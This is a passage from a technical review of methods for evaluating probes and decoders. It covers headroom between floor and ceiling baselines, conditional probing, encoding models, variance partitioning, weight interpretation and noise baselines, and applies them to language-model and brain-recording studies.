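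The first remedy was to leave people out until brain size and gender were no longer correlated. This removed 40% to 46% of the participants, yet the scores often went up. Simulations showed that this happens because the people left out tend to be those who are hard to classify. In one simulated dataset, chosen to make the effect obvious, the decoder misclassified 75% of the cases left out and only 20% of those kept.

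The second was to fit a linear relation between brain size and each voxel's value, and subtract the part that size predicts. When the researchers did this before splitting the data into training and test parts, some scores fell significantly below chance. The subtraction had pushed each voxel's overall correlation with gender unnaturally close to zero, so a voxel that still correlated positively in the training part tended to correlate negatively in the test part. The decoder therefore learned relations that were reversed in the test part. Fitting the relation on the training part alone, and applying it unchanged to the test part, solved the problem. Scores were lower than without the correction but stayed above chance, as one would expect if the scans contain information about gender beyond brain size. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* used this version to remove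 eight confounding variables from magnetic recordings before decoding.

The same subtraction works on activations when the confound is one or two numbers, such as a statement's length. It can't remove wording as a whole, because a text has thousands of word features, often more than there are statements to fit them on. And since the activations depend only on the text and the model's weights, subtracting everything the text determines would leave nothing to decode.

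Another control in brain research is to decode from a place where the information should be absent. *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness* reports that decoding stimuli from white matter and from the fluid around the brain generally worked poorly. For a language model, the natural place to try is the input text, before the model has computed anything.

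### Floors, ceilings and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg turns this comparison into a scale. The floor is the best score that a decoder can reach from a restricted part of the input, chosen so that it does not require the computation in question. The ceiling is the best score from the whole input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

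$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For a numerical target $T$, a restricted input $O$ and a full input $I$, the two reference points are shares of variance:

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance that remains in $T$ once $O$ is known. A noise ceiling reflects how well recordings repeat, whereas this ceiling reflects how far the input determines the target. Despite its name, the floor is not a minimum. A probe can score below it, and $U$ is then negative.

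Probes with very different scores can recover similar shares of the headroom, the gap between floor and ceiling. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. On one dataset the probe scored 0.81, with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.97, so it recovered 57% of the headroom. On another it scored 0.57, with a floor of 0.13 and the same ceiling, so it recovered 52%.

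The most carefully controlled test uses artificial data. Garg trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the overall effect from the results of 32 simulated studies. For each study, the network received an estimated effect and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effects also differed between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the network did not receive. Correct weighting gives each study a weight of $1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$, so the network had to infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the estimates scattered. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights.

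The floor is what the sampling variances alone predict, and the ceiling is what the variances and the estimates predict together. Garg could calculate both exactly because the process that generated the data was known. The table compares data like the training data with data in which sampling variance dominates.

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
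| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered about 80% of the headroom in both cases, although a researcher looking only at the raw scores would conclude that the network's activations had deteriorated. Similarly, the score of a probe for $\tau^2$ itself fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the share of the headroom it recovered stayed at about 0.85.

Headroom can shrink because the floor rises, when the target no longer depends much on the hidden quantity, or because the ceiling falls, when the evidence reveals less about that quantity. Here most of the loss came from the lower ceiling. The network's errors were about 12 times as large as before, and twice as large as those of an ideal method that knows $\tau^2$, compared with 1.03 times on familiar data. The probe result is about what the activations contain, so it doesn't show how well the network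 used that information.

### Four published probing results

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known probing studies of language models and related networks. For three of them, the floor came from decoders that received only short sequences of characters or words from the text and learned from the same training items as the probe. In principle, these sequences contain nearly everything in the text, but the decoders lack the knowledge that a language model acquires in training and any computation based on it. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because estimating it would require knowledge that the training items cannot provide, such as where a city is.

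| Probe's target | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Location, United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Location, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello, black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, black or white, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello, mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
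| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

Where the table gives two scores, the first is for a smaller Llama 2 model and the second is for the 70-billion-parameter model. Location scores are the share of variance explained, and all other scores are accuracies.

The first study, by Gurnee and Tegmark, predicted the coordinates of places from Llama 2's activations at the end of their names. A decoder given only the input's spelling predicts the coordinates surprisingly well, because names follow regional patterns and some inputs had the form "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still recovered most of the headroom for the world and the United States. For New York City, the larger model's score lies within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37) and the smaller model's lies below it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested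 that larger models may form spatial models of a city. The scores do not support this over the simpler explanation that larger models make better use of borough names and street numbers. The New York probes in the original study also did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training.

The second study concerned Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Each move places a disc and turns over at least one of the opponent's, so a disc's colour can change many times. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and argued that the network keeps track of the board. Garg's floor uses features such as who placed each disc and how long ago, but never works out which discs have been turned over. It reaches an accuracy of 0.80. The linear probe reached 0.74, which gives

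$$U = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30 .$$

This figure exaggerates the shortfall because it compares a linear probe with a nonlinear floor. With linear decoders for both, the floor is 0.76 and $U$ is −0.07. In both comparisons, the linear probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks the turning of discs. The nonlinear probe did better, and its share of 0.45 is probably too low because Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues, who reported accuracies of up to 0.98. Against the same floor, an accuracy of 0.98 would give a share of 0.90.

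Later researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe for these labels recovered 92% of the headroom. The network does linearly represent the effect of turning discs, but it encodes the discs relative to that player instead of by colour.

In the third study, Marks and Tegmark's work on truth, the text-only decoder stays close to chance on most datasets. On two sets of number comparisons, however, it reaches 0.97 and 0.99, because number words such as "ninety" at one end of the sentence largely determine the answer. A high probe score within those two datasets is therefore weak evidence. Transfer to another dataset is better evidence, because the cues in one set of sentences rarely help with another. A text-only decoder trained on both number datasets scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while the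 published probes scored 0.97.

In some transfer tests the cues in the text reverse, and the floor drops far below chance. For example, a text-only decoder trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. On the same test, the published probes scored 0.07 for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and 0.55 for the 70-billion-weight model. Crediting the smaller model for beating a floor of zero would be absurd, so Garg does not calculate $U$ in such cases and compares the scores directly.

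The fourth study, by Chen and colleagues, used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, as evidence that the chatbot builds a model of its user. The text-only floors were 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status. The best published probes scored 0.98, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97, all within the floors' margins of error. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the wording reveals the attributes by design. Some of the cues came from the style of the model that played the user. When Garg trained the text-only decoders on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on ones written by Llama 2, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

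### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe's score on the activations with a decoder's score on the input text can understate what the activations add. Suppose that most words have only one possible word class, and that a layer records the class only for the ambiguous ones. A probe on this layer would score worse than a decoder given only the word, even though the layer contains the class in exactly the cases where the word alone doesn't determine it.

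Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the probe the baseline as well. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ joined to the activation $h$, train another on the baseline joined to a list of zeros, and subtract:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B;h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0]).$$

The activation then only has to add information that the baseline lacks. Snoek and colleagues warned against simply adding confounds to a decoder's inputs, because a single score for the combination does not show which input the information came from. Subtracting the baseline's own score addresses this problem.

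The baseline in their experiments was the model's own word vectors, before any context is added. When ELMo's layers were probed separately for word classes, the first layer had an advantage of 0.20 bits over the word vectors and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the layers differ much less than they had seemed to. Hewitt and Liang had suspected this after noticing that words are easier to recognise in the first layer. In the 12-layer RoBERTa, information about word classes had appeared to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part that depends on context persisted and only the part already available from the word vectors faded. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for names or sentiment.

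Conditional probing and $U$ disagree when a layer has discarded something that the restricted input contains, because this lowers $U$ but not the conditional gain. With ideal decoders, $U$ can therefore understate what the activations add but never overstate it. The two measures can also disagree when the data change. In the experiment with simulated studies, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the shifted data, while the headroom, estimated with linear decoders, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain divided by the headroom was about 0.95 both times, so the fall in conditional gain could be mistaken for a loss in the activations.

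The two methods can be combined this way whenever a ceiling is available, which avoids both problems. On Othello, they agree anyway. Adding the activations to the disc-placement features changed a linear decoder's accuracy by −0.001 for black and white, but raised it by 0.180 for mine and theirs.

The choice of baseline often matters more than the choice between the methods. Word vectors come from the trained model and contain some of its knowledge, such as where places are. Using them as the baseline therefore tests only what the layers add to the word vectors. Testing what the whole model adds to the text requires a baseline computed from the text alone.

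### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

The researcher has to choose the floor, because it represents the rival explanation they want to exclude. Garg tried three floors for Othello. The nonlinear black-and-white probe recovered 72% of the headroom over a floor that used only the move number and the square's position. Adding information about the most recent moves lowered this to 68%, and adding who placed each disc lowered it to 45%. A floor that roughly estimated which discs had been turned over would lower it further, and one that applied the rules perfectly would leave no headroom. A researcher who picks the floor after seeing the probe's score can therefore get almost any result. Garg recommends fixing the floor in advance or reporting a series of increasingly strict ones.

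A weak decoder or too little training data can also make the floor too low, which makes the probe look better than it is. The floor and the probe should use the same training items and equally powerful decoders.

When a probe is above the floor, setting the ceiling to 1 lowers its share if the true ceiling is below 1. Several towns can share a name, so no reader of the name could always give the right coordinates. If the true ceiling for places worldwide were 0.95, the larger model's share would rise from 0.77 to 0.88. The ceiling can be estimated with a decoder, but a weak decoder underestimates it. In the simulated studies, the exact ceiling on familiar data was 0.82, while the linear decoder's estimate was only 0.63. The probes' share was 0.78 with the exact ceiling and 0.95 with the linear estimate, where the probe was linear too.

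When the floor and ceiling are close together, $U$ is too unstable to use. One of Chen and colleagues' probes for education scored 0.93 against a floor of 0.97. This small difference gives a $U$ of −1.17, which looks like a severe failure. Raw scores with their margins of error are more informative in such cases.

A probe that only matches the floor does not show that the model lacks the representation. The linear black-and-white probe scored at or below its floor on a network that represents the board almost perfectly in other terms. Likewise, a chatbot may well have a model of its user even though the wording of these conversations predicts the user's attributes as well as the probe does. Testing this would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

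For the probe that reads the truth of statements about cities, the text-only floor is 0.46, slightly below chance, so a near-perfect score recovers almost all the headroom. But this floor does not rule out familiarity as an explanation, because the decoder learns only from the training statements, which don't show how often "Paris" and "France" occur together in ordinary text. A stricter floor would add such counts from a large collection of documents. The counts would probably predict the truth of plain statements about well-known cities so well that little headroom remained. Statements about sums of large numbers would leave far more headroom, because such counts cannot predict whether a sum is right.

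## Predicting activations from features

A probe can score far above its floor even when the feature it reads accounts for very little of the variance in the activations. Suppose that activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, both among true statements and among false ones, and that the two groups' averages are 6 apart. A linear probe would classify 99.9% of the statements correctly, yet truth would account for only about 0.2% of the variance. Because a probe's accuracy doesn't measure this share, neuroscientists also fit encoding models, which predict brain activity from the feature and so do measure it.

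### Which direction suits which question

Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice between a decoder and an encoding model should follow from the research goal. They list five goals:

| Goal | Direction | How flexible the fitted model may be |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a feature is predictable from the activity at all | Decoder | No limit |
| Compare sets of features | Encoding model | No limit, if the sets are comparable |
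| Guide an intervention | Either | No limit |
| Find out whether later stages could easily use the feature | Decoder | Only what a later stage could compute |
| Discover how the system organises the feature | Either | The form of the model is the hypothesis, and simple forms are the most interesting |

Comparing sets of features requires an encoding model because two sets may be equally decodable even when one explains far more of the activity. The set that explains more is probably closer to what the system represents. For interventions, an encoding model can identify single neurons that a feature drives strongly, while a decoder can find a direction across the whole layer.

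The truth probe tests whether truth is easy to read from the activation at the full stop. It can't show whether that activation mostly reflects truth or a competing feature, such as the country or the sentence form.

### Dividing up the variance

An encoding model for activations is usually a linear regression,

$$\hat{h} = W f + b ,$$

where $f$ lists the features of a text, $\hat{h}$ is the predicted activation, and $W$ and $b$ are fitted. Its score is the share of variance explained on held-out texts,

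$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|h_i - \hat{h}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|h_i - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If the only feature is whether the statement is true, the model predicts the average activation of true statements or that of false ones. Since activations have no recording noise, whatever remains unexplained comes from features missing from the list, from relations that a linear model can't capture, or from weights fitted on too little data.

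Features usually overlap, which makes credit hard to assign. Suppose that feature set A, the identity of each word, explains 0.30 of the variance, that feature set B, the word classes, explains 0.25, and that the two together explain 0.35. Variance partitioning divides the total as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{only A} &= R^2_{AB} - R^2_B = 0.35 - 0.25 = 0.10\\
\text{only B} &= R^2_{AB} - R^2_A = 0.35 - 0.30 = 0.05\\
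\text{shared} &= R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{AB} = 0.20
\end{aligned}$$

The contribution of word classes could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.25, and the regression can't narrow that range. The shared part can even be negative, which happens when the combined score of two feature sets is higher than the sum of their separate scores.

A group of features can explain much more variance on its own than it explains uniquely. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) predicted brain responses to language from the latents of a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 XL, sorted into categories such as semantic and lexical. All the latents together explained 0.092 of the variance. The semantic latents alone explained 0.081 (88% of that total), but only 0.048 (52% of the total) was unique to them. The lexical latents explained no unique variance.

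When variance is partitioned between sets of predictors, each part needs its own null distribution. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) partitioned the variance in brain responses between Llama 2 activations and a set of interpretable semantic features. It shuffled the recordings 1,000 times, in blocks to preserve their structure over time, and repeated the whole partition after each shuffle.

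With language models, the experimenter can often avoid the overlap by writing suitable texts. For example, if each country appears in as many true statements as false ones, truth and country are uncorrelated and the shared part is close to zero.

### Why a decoder's weights mislead

It is tempting to skip the encoding model and look at the decoder's weights to see where in the brain a signal lies. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed with a two-channel example why this fails. Channel 1 records the signal of interest $s$ plus the heartbeat $d$, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts one from the other:

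$$1\cdot(s+d) - 1\cdot d = s .$$

The decoder gives both channels equally large weights, although channel 2 contains no signal. In another example, the decoder gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The uninformative channel has a correlation of 0.04 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel. Including it still raises the correlation between the decoder's output and the label to 0.92, because it cancels noise. A surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

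The correction turns the decoder's weights $w$ into an activation pattern $a$, which shows how strongly each channel reflects the decoder's output:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)} ,$$

where $x$ is the recording and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. For the heartbeat example, with $s$ and $d$ independent, this gives $a = (1, 0)$, which correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone. The same pattern results from a regression that predicts each channel from the decoder's output, so the correction amounts to fitting an encoding model with one feature.

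For a truth probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A logistic probe, like the one used by Poulis and colleagues, needs the full formula.

The distinction matters when researchers compare probes from different datasets. For example, activations might consist of three numbers, with truth affecting only the first. In one dataset, the topic of the statements also affects the first number and, at a third of the strength, the second. In the other dataset, it affects the first and third numbers in the same way. The best probes have weights $(1, -3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -3)$, which are almost perpendicular (a cosine similarity of 0.1), while both patterns are $(1, 0, 0)$. Neither probe would transfer well, because each cancels only the effect of topic in its own training data. Azizian and colleagues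 reported perpendicular weights and poor transfer for probes of correct answers, but a model that represents truth in the same way across datasets could produce both results. Comparing the patterns would help to determine whether the model does so.

Weights can also fail to show a signal that is present. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that when two voxels are equally informative, a penalty on the weights may cause the fitting procedure to use one and give the other a weight of zero. The weights of encoding models have the same problem, since each depends on which other features are in the model. The simplest remedy Kriegeskorte and Douglas give is to interpret only how well a model predicts.

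### Good predictions do not identify the code

Even a good prediction doesn't show which features the system uses. In one simulation, each whole number from 0 to 99,999 was written in binary, as a row of 17 zeros and ones representing the activity of 17 voxels. A regression then predicted this activity from the number's five decimal digits. For the 10% of numbers held out from fitting, the predicted pattern was closer to the right binary pattern than to about 70% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated voxels contain no decimal digits, but the regression succeeds because the two codes are systematically related. For example, the first decimal digit largely determines the leading binary digit, which is 1 from 65,536 upwards.

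Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the mistaken inference the feature fallacy. In the simplest case, the features $f_1$ and $f_2$ make the same predictions as $f_1+f_2$ and $f_1-f_2$, because any weighted sum of one pair is also a weighted sum of the other. A penalty on large weights favours some feature sets over others, but infinitely many sets still perform equally well.

They also warn against treating a significant score for a single model as support for that model, because even a bad model can explain some variance. A score supports a theory only when compared with the scores of rival models and with the ceiling. In the number example, a regression on binary digits would reach an $R^2$ of 1 and show that the decimal model is second best. But this comparison works only if someone thinks to include the right features.

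### Competing features in a model's activations

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, applied this comparison to artificial networks with what they call an encoding probe. They predicted activations from several feature sets at once, then removed one set at a time, refitted the regression, and measured how much the unexplained variance rose. This puts all the features on one scale, the share of the activations' variance that each accounts for. Conditional probing also controls for a competing feature, but it measures how well a label can be read from the activations.

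Their clearest result comes from wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers. An ordinary probe of the original model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, so these accuracies don't show which matters more to the activations. Removing the sound features from the encoding probe worsened its predictions of the activations more than removing the speaker's identity did.

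Shen and colleagues then trained a copy of the model to identify speakers. In its top layers, speaker identity accounted for almost all the variance, and removing the sound features made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the same layers well above the baseline. In a copy trained to transcribe speech instead, speaker identity remained decodable but contributed very little.

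For text, the researchers tested whether BERT represents grammar or only words that happen to go with certain grammatical roles. Removing either the word features or the grammatical features increased the unexplained variance at every layer, though removing the word features had a larger effect. The correlation between grammar and the word features therefore can't fully explain why grammar can be decoded. This conclusion depends on how well the word features capture word identity. They were static 100-dimensional word vectors, from which a linear classifier could predict the word class only 63% of the time.

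The size of a feature set also affects its score. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, to match the number of acoustic features, the words' contribution to wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value. With 10 dimensions, it fell to 29%. Rankings of different feature sets are therefore unreliable, and Shen and colleagues place more trust in comparisons of the same features across models. They also checked whether the results came merely from having fewer inputs by shuffling a feature set instead of removing it, and the results were nearly identical.

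The same method would suit the truth probe, with the city, the country, the presence of "not", the sentence form and the truth of the statement as features. If truth explained 0.2% of the variance in the activation at the full stop and the country explained 30%, the probe would be just as accurate, but it would be misleading to describe the activation as a representation of truth.

### Descriptions as encoding models

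An encoding model can also use a feature written in English. Bills and colleagues introduced this idea for neurons in 2023 with a method called simulation scoring. They gave a language model a text and a description of a neuron, and prompted it to estimate the neuron's activity at each token. The score is the correlation between the estimated and actual activity. The interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders described earlier originated in this work.

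The research group EleutherAI reviewed the method in 2024 and found that it scores broad descriptions too highly. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "active on the word *stop*" leaves out the condition, yet the simulated activity can still correlate highly with the real activity, because the simulation is right wherever the latent is active. The method is also expensive. EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, compared with $1,300 with its own method and an open model.

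The cheaper methods replace the token-by-token estimate with simpler tasks:

| Method | Task for the language model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimate the activity at every token | Favours broad descriptions, expensive |
| Detection | Pick out the passages in which the latent is active | Random passages rarely test whether the description is too broad |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the active ones | The model almost never noticed wrong markings |
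| Generation | Write new passages that should activate the latent | May miss some of the cases in which it is active |

Average scores on detection and fuzzing correlated only moderately with simulation scores (0.61). Many descriptions did not produce texts that activated the latent, a failure that appeared in generation scoring but not in the other scores. Descriptions based only on the texts with the strongest activity were too narrow and fitted weaker activity poorly, while examples drawn from the whole range gave better results.

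All of these methods describe the input that activates a latent, so they miss latents that are better understood by their effect on the output. EleutherAI found a latent that was active on an apparently unrelated mix of function words and punctuation marks, and that made the tokens "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. No description of the input would have scored well, even though the latent's effect on the output is simple.

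SASC (Summarize and Score), which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same approach to brains and language models. It works on anything that turns a text into a number. The method collects the short phrases that produce the largest responses and has a language model suggest what they have in common. The language model then writes new texts that fit the suggestion and others that don't, and the score is the difference between the average responses to the two groups. Singh and colleagues used SASC on parts of BERT and on fMRI voxels. For the voxels, the responses to the new texts came from a fitted encoding model rather than from a person in a scanner, so a description can fit the encoding model but not the voxel. Researchers don't need an encoding model when they study a language model, because they can run the new texts through it directly.

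### Variance explained by sparse autoencoders

Researchers also report how much of the variance in activations a sparse autoencoder explains. The formula is the same as for an encoding model, but the test is much easier to pass. An encoding model must predict the activation from properties of the text, while an autoencoder receives the activation itself and only has to rebuild it from a limited number of latents. (Natural language autoencoders have a similar score, with an English description in place of the latents.)

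High values are therefore common and don't show that the latents mean anything. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports values of about 95% for autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-70m, autoencoders explained about the same share of variance whether the model was trained or untrained. The paper attributes this to regularities in the text, which appear in the activations even before training.

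*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows that researchers may understand little of an activation that an autoencoder reconstructs well. The paper studied a language model completing sentences with the right person's name. An autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance in the activation at the end of the sentence, but the 15 latents that the researchers had interpreted as carrying information about names explained only 30.7%. Hundreds of uninterpreted latents accounted for the rest.

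### Variance and importance

A few directions can dominate the score. In the same experiment, keeping only the ten most active latents for each input explained 84% of the variance. $R^2$ sums squared errors over all the numbers in an activation, so numbers that vary a lot count for more. If one of the 4,096 numbers accounts for 60% of the variance, a feature that perfectly predicts only that number scores 0.60, while a feature set that perfectly predicts all the others scores 0.40. Rescaling every number to the same variance before scoring prevents this, but it gives numbers that may have no effect on the output the same weight as the rest.

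The more serious problem is that a feature's share of the variance may be a poor measure of its role. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were ones. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new lists, and the final layer computed each as a weighted sum of the preceding layer's activations. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that preceding layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

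Part of the gap arose because networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned sooner take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest arose because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with different intermediate steps, and a regression on the final answer misses the variance from these steps. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and used every combination of the four relevant inputs as features.

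Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, where features that came earlier in the model's output also accounted for more variance. So a small share of variance is weak evidence that a feature is unimportant. For the truth probe, even a 0.2% share would be compatible with a large effect on what the model writes next.

These biases also distort comparisons between systems. Networks trained only on hard features sometimes resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. If brains have similar biases, a language model could predict brain activity well because it shares the brain's easy features, even if it computes the hard ones differently or not at all.

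### Prediction scores in brain research

Neuroscientists have debated for years what they can conclude when a language model's activations predict brain recordings. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) notes that successful prediction shows that the activations contain information relevant to the brain's responses, but doesn't show which components carry it.

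Jia makes the broadest criticism in the reanalysis described earlier, arguing that prediction scores are not enough, and sets three further requirements. The model's relations to different recording sites should resemble the relations among the sites themselves. Removing one kind of information from the activations, such as how predictable each word is, should specifically worsen the predictions that depend on it. Finally, the score should come reasonably close to the ceiling set by the agreement between brain recordings.

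None of the 146 final comparisons met any of the four requirements. Looser standards would have produced many apparent successes. For example, 1,224 of 2,304 comparisons showed a positive similarity between model and brain before Jia subtracted the best control.

Because nothing had passed the test, Jia checked whether it was too strict by running it on cases that should pass. An artificial signal planted in simulated data met all four requirements. In one dataset, Jia replaced the language model with brain recordings from one session, and these passed the test of relations against another session on all nine summary measures. But in a second dataset, one person's recordings failed that test against another person's on all nine. The test of relations can therefore miss similarities between two human brains, so a language model's failure on that dataset is weak evidence that the model differs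 from the brain.

Jia acknowledges that strict controls can also remove genuine effects of language. One of the controls shuffles the order of the tokens but keeps the words intact, so the comparison excludes information about individual words that the model and the brain may share. The models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion weights.

In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori and Kay (2026) predicted brain responses from sparse autoencoder latents instead of activations, to see which features drove the predictions. They also tested surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, as a competing feature. The latents that captured the most general information in the activations predicted brain responses best, which suggests that the match does not depend on quirks of the language model. In the frontal language regions, however,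 surprisal alone did relatively well. A study that used only activations could have credited their many dimensions for predictions that surprisal can make alone.

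## Separating what was read from what the decoder's language model supplied

A decoder built on a language model can write fluent, plausible and sometimes correct text even when it reads nothing from the activations, because its language model has learned which words and facts usually go together. A truth probe that reads nothing useful does no better than guessing, so the failure is visible in its score. The image generators described earlier likewise produced convincing pictures even from shuffled brain data. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) proposes a measure of how much such pictures depend on the brain recording, but nobody has yet validated it.

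Bayes' rule separates the two sources of a decoded text. For a recording $r$ and a candidate text $w$,

$$p(w \mid r) \propto p(r \mid w)\, p(w).$$

The first factor on the right, $p(r \mid w)$, measures how well the text accounts for the recording. The second is the language prior, the probability of the text before anyone looks at the recording. If the recording contains no information about the text, $p(r \mid w)$ is the same for every candidate, and the best output is the text with the highest prior probability.

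A strong prior helps people who communicate through an implant because it corrects errors, but it can mislead researchers who treat the output as evidence about the recording.

### Stories decoded from fMRI

In 2023, Tang, LeBel and colleagues, in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, decoded stories that people heard in an fMRI scanner. Their method works much like Kay and colleagues' identification of photographs, except that a language model supplies the candidates:

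1. Fit an encoding model for each person, which predicts the fMRI response from the meaning of the words the person is hearing.
2. Keep a small set of candidate texts, and have a language model propose likely continuations of each.
3. Use the encoding model to predict the response that each extended candidate should evoke.
4. Keep the candidates whose predictions best fit the recorded response, and repeat from step 2.

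The language model makes every candidate fluent, so fluency is no evidence that the decoder works. Tang and colleagues therefore had the language model generate texts without brain data, and found that the decoded texts were more similar to the real story than these were.

Examples of the decoded text show why it must be compared with text generated without brain data. In one story, the narrator mentions not having a driver's licence yet, and the text decoded from one person's brain includes the words "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". At another point, the narrator describes a woman who washes dogs for a living and wants to be a vet, but the text decoded from a different person is about someone with a degree in art history and a PhD. The two passages are equally fluent. A reader who knows the story will notice the matches, but any model that writes personal stories will sometimes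 mention cars, quarrels and tears. The comparison shows how much similarity to expect from that alone, but not which details of a particular passage came from the brain.

### EEG decoders that do as well on noise

*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter version of this test to EEG decoders. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. An encoder network processes the EEG for each word, and BART, a pretrained language model, turns the result into a sentence. The researchers trained decoders on either real EEG or random numbers, then tested each on both. They scored the output with BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of its words that also occur in the correct sentence.

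| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 | BLEU-1 when given the correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

BART did no better with EEG than with noise. Of two other language models, T5 scored about one point higher with EEG than with noise, and Pegasus scored about half a point lower.

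Earlier evaluations missed the problem, as the last column shows, because they gave the model the correct previous words each time it predicted the next one. This is called teacher forcing. It is normal during training, but it makes a test far too easy. After "It's not a particularly good", a language model can guess "film" without any brain data. Teacher forcing almost tripled the scores for both EEG and noise. Without it, given EEG for a lukewarm film review, the decoder wrote a sentence about someone elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946. Given noise, it wrote about someone educated at the University of Virginia.

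Testing an EEG-trained decoder on noise can show whether it uses its input, but a drop in the score would be ambiguous, because noise may be unlike anything in the training data and could disrupt the decoder for that reason alone. Training and testing a decoder on noise avoids this problem. That decoder can still learn what the training sentences have in common, such as how often they begin with "He was", but it can't learn anything from the brain, so its score is the better baseline.

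Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models on the same collection of recordings, and again the scores for EEG and noise were statistically indistinguishable. They suspected the data were the problem, because EEG changes considerably from one day to the next and the collection lacks repeated readings of the same sentence across days. They therefore recorded two people silently recalling sentences over eight days, with some sentences repeated 16 times. Their decoders predicted an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a sentence's meaning, instead of the words. The predictions correlated with the correct embeddings at 0.09 to 0.17 when the input was EEG, and at 0.01 to 0.07 when it was noise.

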